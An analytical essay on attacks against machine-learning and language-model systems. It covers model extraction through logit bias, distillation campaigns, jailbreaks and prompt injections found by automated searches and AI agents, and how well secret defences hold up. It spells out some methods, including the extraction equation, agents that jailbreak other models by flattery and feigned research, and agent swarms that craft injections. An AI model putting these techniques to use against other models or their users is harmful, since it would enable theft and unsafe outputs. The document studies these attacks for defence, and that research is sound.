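A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it first converts the prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). It then multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score called a logit:

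z = W · g(p).

In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, the hidden dimension h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 logits that depend on only 4,096 numbers. If the vocabulary had three tokens and h were 2, all answers would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an attacker could find the plane from a few of them.

An attacker who sees all the logits can send random prompts and check whether each new answer is a combination of earlier ones. For Pythia 1.4B, another open-weight model, the number of independent answers stopped growing at 2,048, the value of h. The attacker can use h to estimate the size of the whole model. The attacker can also recover W from the collected answers, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

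OpenAI's API didn't return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. But it also let users add a "logit bias" B to the score of any token they chose, for instance to steer the model towards certain words. The attacker adds a large B to four tokens at a time, which lifts them into the top five beside the token R that was already most likely. If y is a log-probability in the answer, then

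z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

so each query reveals four logits relative to R. He repeats this until he has the whole vocabulary, and then moves to the next prompt.

Extracting the full layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack recovered only the hidden dimension, h, for $200 and $800. Extracting the full layer would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the recovered dimensions were correct.

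The attack recovers only a model's last layer, which in LLaMA 7B would be 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2 percent of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover the layer before it, and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered. But the attack was the first to extract precise information from a commercial language model of this kind. It used two convenience features of the company's API, and the company had kept even the model's size secret.

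### What happens when a company returns less

Companies can make extraction harder by returning fewer scores. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries they needed to recover one logit under different restrictions, always assuming that the attacker could set some kind of logit bias.

| Scores in the answer | Queries per logit | Accuracy of the recovered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.25 | 23 bits |
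| Top one | 1.0 | 6 bits |
| None, only the chosen token | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Removing all the scores thus makes the attack about 15 times as expensive, which might deter a student but not a rival company. None of these methods works without a logit bias. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had never offered one, and its models were not vulnerable, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

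The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Users of OpenAI's models could still set a logit bias, but it no longer affected the log-probabilities they got back. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes code that relied on the old behaviour and had stopped working.

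Around the same time, OpenAI began to return up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five, as a user noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that one such answer is enough to tell which number format a model uses internally, and found that OpenAI had switched from a 32-bit to a 16-bit format between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the user hadn't asked about. Neither result exposes the model's parameters, but both reveal information that a company might have assumed was hidden.

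Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* points out that attackers can share the work. Once one attacker has collected enough of a model's answers to determine the space in which they all lie, anyone with that collection can reconstruct another complete answer with about 800 queries instead of 25,000. OpenAI had asked Carlini's group not to publish the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of 4,096. They had measured about 4,600 and rounded down because developers usually choose powers of two, so the estimate is partly a guess.

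### Improving an attack between attempts

An attacker can search for a jailbreak without the model's parameters, as long as he can tell whether each attempt was better than the last. If the system returns log-probabilities, he can see that the model was much closer to complying on the second of two attempts, even when the refusals are identical word for word.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used log-probabilities to attack models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They started from a prompt template, sometimes adapted to the target, and randomly changed a suffix, looking for changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word of agreement. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several Llama models. The Claude models of the time did not return log-probabilities, which blocked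 this method, but the researchers still reached 100 percent on them with either a transfer attack or an API feature that let users write the beginning of the model's answer.

Even without scores, a refusal gives the attacker some information. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, introduces a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker reads the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach, while the defender treats every message as the start of a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 8.3 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1 percent against GPT-5.4, and up to 19 percent overall.

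A company that tested only first attempts would have badly underestimated its risk. It is less clear how much the attackers gained from reading the replies. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. Separating learning from repetition would require running the same attackers for 15 rounds without showing them the replies.

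The averages also hide large differences. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 failed 60 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed 7 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone. A defender who tests with only one attacking model is therefore likely to miss many of the attacks that others would find.

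### Two secret models that outsiders copied

Proofpoint's spam filter for company email wrote numerical scores into message headers, the technical lines most readers never see. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) collected scored messages and trained a copycat model on them. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the pair used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live system let through.

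An outsider could get the scores by emailing a nonexistent address. If the customer's mail server was carelessly configured, it returned the message with the scores still in the header. This gave the attacker something close to black-box access with full scores, although Proofpoint never meant to offer a query service.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the weakness as low in severity. The company says that the copied score was only an intermediate step in spam detection and played no part in detecting malware. It also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also use a second engine, which adapts to each recipient in real time. If so, a copy would soon be out of date. These are a vendor's statements about its own product, but they are compatible with the researchers' finding that the copy was good enough to get some emails past the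 filter. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, but would then lose a record that many of them used to see how the filter had judged a message.

Apple's NeuralHash was a secret model that researchers copied without any queries. Apple designed it to detect known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters converts a picture into 128 numbers, and a second step reduces these to a 96-bit code, or hash. Similar pictures should get the same hash, which the system compares with an encrypted list of hashes of known images. The comparison had to start on the user's device, so Apple had to put the network there. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac.

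They then had white-box access and could use gradients. They took 10,000 ordinary photographs and altered each until its hash matched that of a picture of a dog, which stood in for an image on the secret list. This succeeded for about 91 percent of the photographs, after 1,190 steps on average, and the changes were often hard to notice. Someone could use the method to make innocent pictures trigger an alarm. The 91 percent figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because for each photograph the researchers chose the nearest of 20,580 dog hashes as the target. An attacker who needed one particular hash might succeed less often, and would also have to know a hash on the real list. Apple could not have slowed the attack by limiting queries, because every step ran on the attacker's own computer.

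### Copying a model's abilities

Since 2024, the main disputes over copying have been about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The copy has different parameters and may have a different design, but it gains some of the original's abilities. Distillation doesn't require scores, because a long written answer contains a lot of information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the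 US radio station WDEZ reported.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US restrictions on selling them chips, and its accusations rely on account records that outsiders cannot check. The three developers had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations in February. Other evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American ones. It seems safe to conclude that distillation is common, but not that every accusation is correct.

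It is harder to say how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six companies' strategies and say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, so some of the details must be wrong.

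Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Anthropic objects that these companies used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on commercial use in China. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

### Limits on queries, answers and accounts

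Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send, work best against attacks that need many queries from one account. They would hardly have hindered the attack that extracted a small model with 1,485 queries. They are also hard to use against distillation, because the traffic comes from so many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A limit low enough to prevent this would also stop many programmers who use the model every day.

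Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit, on the number of logit-bias queries about the same prompt. The company would have to set this limit independently of the model's real width, since otherwise the limit would reveal the width. Because an attacker can open several accounts, the company would also have to keep a single record of all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk for honest users. Companies can also look for suspicious patterns in past queries, though Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade such detectors.

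Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. This makes extra work for students, researchers and small firms, who are probably among the users least able to afford an ordinary contract. Determined distillers can go through a reseller instead. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests, so blocking the network also cuts off people who may have done nothing wrong.

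An attacker learns less from each query when the system gives less detailed answers. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. Anthropic tested how much this hinders copying, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026). A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8 percent. Summaries also deprive honest users of a way to check how the model reached its answer.

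Attackers can sometimes recover a model's hidden reasoning. Distillers have asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, or to write it between special tags. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering hidden reasoning from sessions that users had published online. Some of it contained the users' access keys, so the risk extends to customers.

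Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from editing the history of a conversation, using a classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, and lowering the limits of accounts that keep trying. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 percent less data, but Anthropic calls the evidence early and can count only the extraction it recognises. Distillers can also turn to a competitor's model with weaker protection.

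The same source also reports the measures' drawbacks. Some developers had to rewrite their software. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, which could still mean hundreds of harmless requests in every million, and customers now pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, since distillers are paying customers. Losing that revenue gives a company a reason not to act if it expects its competitors to keep serving distillers.

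The US agencies recommend a less visible measure, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil the training data without revealing to the distiller that the company has noticed him, although the agencies say that some distillers already test answers for such tampering. It is worse than a refusal for an honest customer whom the company suspects by mistake, because he pays for a degraded answer and has no reason to doubt it.

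Restricting scores also makes it harder for customers to check on the company. Finlayson and colleagues show that the scores contain a signature that changes when the company retrains the model. Customers can use it to detect an unannounced update, or to find out that a product sold as new is someone else's open-weight model. The researchers therefore prefer to keep the scores available, and they argue that the leak does companies little harm because it doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model. This seems right for the last layer alone, but the argument is weaker for full scores in general, which also make distillation and jailbreaks easier.

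## Whether attackers have the skill to use what is published

Researchers developed most of the attacks described so far. A criminal who reads about one still has to understand it, get the code to run and adapt it to his target. Shevlane and Dafoe call this ability "absorption capacity". If few attackers have it, public knowledge gives attackers less of an advantage than the research literature suggests.

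### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers usually ignore the methods in research papers because simple tricks take less effort and work well enough. Some of the evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers and refers uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these, until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

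The tricks on these 100 pages were crude, and none required computing a gradient. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, and left out both the logo and the name on six. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out gradient methods, since only the attacker knows how he made a page. They don't discuss a weakness in their sample, which covers only attacks that confused the detector. A fully successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. The study could therefore have missed the most effective attacks.

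Facebook's spam detection shows why a published attack may not fit a real target. The system first checks whether a program is posting, then whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and then whether the account behaves like a normal user's. Only the last layer, after these three checks, examines the post's content, and it uses most of the models that researchers like to attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped him and may get different responses to the same post, which makes it hard to improve an attack through repeated queries.

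A phishing contest in 2021 suggests that attackers can sometimes replace skill with automation. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a probability. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used their detailed knowledge of web pages and needed only 320 queries, but they finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. A team of one finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, apparently using a program that automated most of the process. That approach requires a target that allows thousands of queries, which Facebook's first layer is meant to prevent.

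Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. The experiments used images in 63 percent of the papers, while only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20 percent included experiments on real machine learning systems. Most of these papers contain little that a spammer could use directly.

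Even an attacker who understood the research might not bother with it. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example takes much less work than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. He also asked why Sophos should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

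This is a good argument about which defences to build first, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means attackers succeed without special skill. It is also based on the methods attackers choose, which are weak evidence of what they could do if they had to. If detectors could handle blurred logos, phishers would have more reason to try something harder.

### What companies have noticed

Surveys of practitioners suggest that defenders lack skill too. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a later study of 72 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that the practitioners knew little about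 threats because they put functionality first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning found that 41 percent had no protection for their models.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners which attacks they had seen and which worried them. They found nothing that predicted which organisations would encounter threats. The number of defences an organisation had was related to whether it had encountered threats or expected to become a target. This makes sense if an organisation can tell when someone attacks it, but Kumar's interviews suggest that many can't.

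Counts of incidents also miss attacks that nobody noticed. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The database doesn't support that prediction, but it contains only failures that someone noticed and reported, so it omits spammers who get past a filter unnoticed, however sophisticated their methods.

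Most of these surveys and counts also date from before 2023, when an attacker who wanted to use a research method generally had to program it himself or find someone who could.

### Tools that replace expertise

Today an attacker can often download a program to carry out attacks. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools for testing language models and agents, including garak from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft. Garak tries a range of jailbreaks, prompt injections and other attacks on a model, so its user doesn't have to design any of them. The tools are meant for defenders, but anyone can run them.

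Published attack programs are less useful to attackers because developers can run them first. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, looked for published programs that adapt a prompt injection to the target. Most researchers had withheld their code or attack models for fear of misuse. Siren, the only open-source attack program that Kurakin's team could reproduce, had a very low success rate even against an older generation of models.

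Published jailbreak techniques stay useful longer than the exact prompts, because companies tend to block well-known prompts. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, rewrote most of the 67 techniques they collected, which came mainly from papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine the techniques in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026, the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

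| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini. But an attacker who already has the toolkit, which a team of specialists built, can find a universal jailbreak for $58, so he hardly needs an expert.

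Finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that these techniques can never work. If the combinations were a fair sample, the result suggests that fewer than about 0.3 percent succeed, which could still be as many as 300,000 out of 100 million. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers. These attacks are often stronger, and AI can now carry them out.

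### AI that does the attacker's work

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations with no further human help. The attacking models mostly flattered their targets, pretended to be doing research and made their requests gradually more harmful. For 68 of 70 forbidden requests, at least one attacking model got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target.

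The paper reports this as a 97 percent success rate, which is misleading because it pools 36 pairs of attacking and target models. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to 3 percent of the requests, compared with 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The choice of attacking model mattered just as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 percent of requests and Qwen3 on 13 percent, largely because Qwen3's messages to the target repeatedly included its plans. An unskilled person could therefore do well in 2025 if they chose a good attacking model and a weak target.

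Breaking a published defence usually takes programming as well as persuasion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers. The researchers, who are leading specialists, first had to get the defences running themselves. They chose 211 papers with public code and spent a few hours on each, but could reproduce only 46, mainly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

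These papers yielded 51 working defences. For each one, an agent received the code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures slightly. The attack counted as successful if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. The agent worked in four steps:

1. It made the defended classifier run as a single function from a picture to probabilities.
2. It rewrote that function so that it could calculate gradients.
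3. It moved each picture one step along the gradient, to check that the direction was useful.
4. It ran the full gradient attack.

An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21 percent. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The agents failed mostly at ordinary engineering. None broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

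Giving these agents the paper that described the defence didn't help, and sometimes made them do worse. Even a paper explaining how someone had already broken the defence didn't significantly improve their results. They got stuck before the point where such information would have been useful.

AI agents' scores rose quickly. In July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defences. Several agents together broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of simplified versions written as exercises for students. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are a minimum for what agents can do today.

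Newer agents have made much better use of published research. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code of 33 existing attacks, most of them descendants of the 2023 method that appends a meaningless suffix to a request. The agent repeatedly wrote a new attack algorithm, tested it and used the results to plan the next one. One target was an OpenAI model that filters dangerous messages. The agent's best algorithm got past it on 80 percent of test requests about weapons of mass destruction, against 48 percent for the best existing method. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100 and 82 percent. The agent had developed the algorithm used on the Meta model entirely on three smaller, unrelated models.

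The agent did much better with access to earlier work. In one experiment, it had to find suffixes that made a small model produce random text, and the researchers measured its remaining error (loss). Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 when given all 33 attacks, but only to 2.12 when given just the original 2023 method and an internet connection. Most of its progress came from combining and tuning published ideas, and new ideas were rare. Publication may therefore help attackers more than it used to, since an agent can try combinations that no human has had time to test. However, the researchers had already turned the published methods into a library of working code, which is the step where the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed. All these attacks also need white-box access.

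Other agents attack working products without access to the model's parameters. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one against the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, which ran on Chinese open-weight models in these tests. The attacking agent first wrote down why it expected an attack to work and what result would prove it wrong, then ran the attack and revised its theory. After at most about 100 practice attacks in each setting, it had one attempt at each new task and succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the best of five other automated methods.

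One comparison in the results also counts against the idea that attackers need much skill. When the researchers replayed the attacks published with the three benchmarks, success averaged about 37 percent across the same settings, better than any of the rival methods. Copying was often enough against targets this weak, although experts had written those attacks for these particular tasks, which a criminal with a different goal could not count on.

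Stronger targets require more capable attackers. By autumn 2026, prompt injections from a public contest for human experts succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then had teams of AI agents try to find injections that worked. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts, and each attempt received a score for how close it came to succeeding. Their goals were deliberately harmless, such as making an assistant that was booking a tutoring session record someone's vital signs instead. A model therefore could not resist by recognising that the action was dangerous. It had to ignore the hidden instruction because it did not come from the user.

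The teams of agents reliably succeeded, even against models that had seemed robust, and they did better against every target when they ran on a more capable model. If this pattern holds, human attackers will be able to mount better attacks whenever a better model comes out, without learning anything themselves. But the researchers had switched off the separate protections that Google puts around Gemini, and the agents could see how the target responded to every attempt. A criminal who hides instructions in a web page usually gets no such feedback unless he builds a copy of the victim's system to practise on.

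### Whether the same tools help defenders

Developers can use these methods on their own models before release, without query limits or anyone trying to stop them. They also have far more computing power than most attackers. OpenAI spent over 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It says it will continue the search after release, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

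A developer can keep the best attacker for itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to write prompt injections by playing against models that were learning to resist them. In one comparison, it beat human experts by a wide margin. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 but doesn't release GPT-Red to outsiders. An early version discovered a new kind of attack that could work 95 percent of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol now fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

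The last figure measures Sol's resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker it trained against, and another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. The experiments at Google DeepMind are a reason for caution, although they didn't include OpenAI's models. Timm and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak for Sol and didn't find one, which is some independent evidence that its defences are good, but that result concerns a different kind of attack.

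Finding a weakness helps defenders only if they can then fix it. Mao and colleagues wrote patches for the conditions that made their attacks possible. On one benchmark, where the attacks had succeeded about 76 percent of the time, the patches cut the success rate by 41 percentage points, 14 points more than the best general defence. Roughly a third of attacks would presumably still succeed. Some kinds of defence also hold up better than others against attacks adapted to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automatically adapted prompt injections defeated four of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on a small OpenAI model. Only Progent withstood them. Defences that restrict the whole system generally offered more protection.

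Some developers don't use what they already know. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described methods, which other companies already use, could have prevented the failures they found in Grok and Gemini. When xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that experts had found on the old model stopped working. In the other four areas, the new model had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. Google and xAI surely have the expertise to run a collection of mostly public attacks, so a lack of skill can't explain these failures.

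Effort seems to matter more than a model's capability. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although the institute's testers eventually broke every model. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

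Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for non-experts. But in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. How long expertise remains an obstacle depends partly on how soon less careful people can reproduce such techniques.

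## Whether a defence is safer when its design is secret

A company that worries about capable attackers may want to hide how its defences work. Security engineers call relying on this secrecy "security through obscurity". They mostly distrust it, for reasons that go back to nineteenth-century military ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Another was that its users should be able to change the key whenever they liked. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a changeable key.

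An army that uses a cipher in hundreds of places has to expect the enemy to capture a copy of the instructions eventually. If the cipher's security depends on keeping its design secret, the army then has to invent a new cipher and teach it to everyone, whereas if only the key is secret, it can send out a new key.

Many researchers apply the same reasoning to machine learning:

1. Attackers will eventually learn or infer how a defence works.
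2. The defender can't cheaply replace a defence that attackers understand.
3. The defender should therefore judge a defence by how well it resists attackers who know its design.

An adaptive attack is designed with a particular defence in mind, while a static attack is fixed in advance without considering the defence.

### Whether attackers learn the design

Attackers can often read about a defence because its designers published it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences for image classifiers, and the designers of every one had released their code or supplied it on request. Companies publish less, but researchers have reverse-engineered several products that ran on customers' own machines, including Apple's NeuralHash and Cylance's malware detector. These cases show that outsiders can discover a secret design, but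 not how often they do, because a design that stayed secret would not appear in the literature. A defence that runs only on the company's servers is also harder to reverse-engineer.

Attackers may not need to know a defence's design to get past it. The attacker in *AutoDojo* knows the general types of defence against prompt injection and what each tends to react to, but not which defence an AI agent has, or whether it has one. A language model uses earlier attempts and their success rates to guess which type of defence is active, then writes a new injection. After six rounds, the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, had risen from 0 to 28 percent on a small OpenAI model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6 percent.

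An attacker needs some sign of whether an attempt worked to infer anything. *AutoDojo* assumes that he can count his successes, which is reasonable if he is redirecting payments to his own account. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the system returns an ordinary answer whether or not the injection survived, so the attacker has to infer from the wording whether it did.

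Defenders can safely assume that attackers will know how a defence works if it is published or if customers install it. This assumption is less certain for an unpublished defence that runs on a server and gives attackers little feedback.

### Why a model has no key

A typical cipher key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. With a good cipher, a guess that is wrong in a single bit is useless. If a key leaks, its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second, and an attacker who wants to read new messages has to start over.

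Secret parameters protect a model less well than a secret key protects encrypted data. However many parameters there are, an attacker doesn't have to guess them, because an attack built on a surrogate with different parameters will still work on the target some of the time. Retraining the model also helps less than changing a key, since the new version is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

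Retraining can have other drawbacks too. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on AI agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker places a harmless-looking pop-up on a page to lead the agent to a malicious site. A detector called WARD stopped almost none of these attacks, which succeeded 87 percent of the time on one type of agent and 91.5 percent on another. After the researchers retrained WARD on their attack pages, it stopped all the attacks, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 76.7 percent on the first type of agent and 38.9 percent on the other.

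Few people would use an agent that stopped at three out of four harmless pop-ups. Training on more harmless examples might reduce the false alarms. But the figures for the new detector come from the original attack pages, and attackers who knew about the retraining could design new pages. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on a narrow set of known attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind therefore generated thousands of varied attacks to train Gemini 2.5.

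Some defences contain a small secret that is easy to change. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a piece of text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The defender can change the word at any time, but this doesn't make it work like a cipher key. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel in every case they tested. In practice runs, they measured how likely the model was to repeat the word, but the finished attack text in their example didn't contain it. That text redefined the model's real task in ordinary language and left the model able to repeat the word.

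The second premise is therefore better supported in machine learning than in cryptography. A defender can restore security by replacing a compromised cipher with another good one, but may pay to replace a compromised model and get one with the same weaknesses.

### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published the best-known early test of the principle in machine learning, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences resisted white-box attackers.

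Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient, which white-box attacks normally follow, useless to the attacker but did not correct the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose a defence passes each picture x through a cleaning function g before the classifier f sees it, so that the output is f(g(x)). If g includes a step such as rounding, it has no useful gradient, and a standard attack gets stuck. But a cleaned picture looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can run the full defence to get the output, and then pretend that g changes nothing when he calculates the gradient:

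∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example. An attacker who didn't know about g would have no reason to try this.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. In four cases, the classifier's accuracy on altered pictures fell to zero. They let the attacker know everything except the random choices that some defences make when an input arrives, which are the closest thing these defences have to a key. An attacker who knows how those choices are distributed can still average over many of them.

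The two defences that did not hide their gradients did better. One was adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. It kept 47 percent accuracy under attack, although its designers had published the method in full. An attacker who knows exactly how a defence works therefore cannot always defeat it, though 47 percent accuracy would be too low for most products.

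Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then broke all 13 defences it examined. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

The designers had full knowledge of their own defences but did not know how to break them. Many had reused an attack written for an older defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. So a test that gives attackers full knowledge can still be too easy to pass if they lack the skill or motivation to use it.

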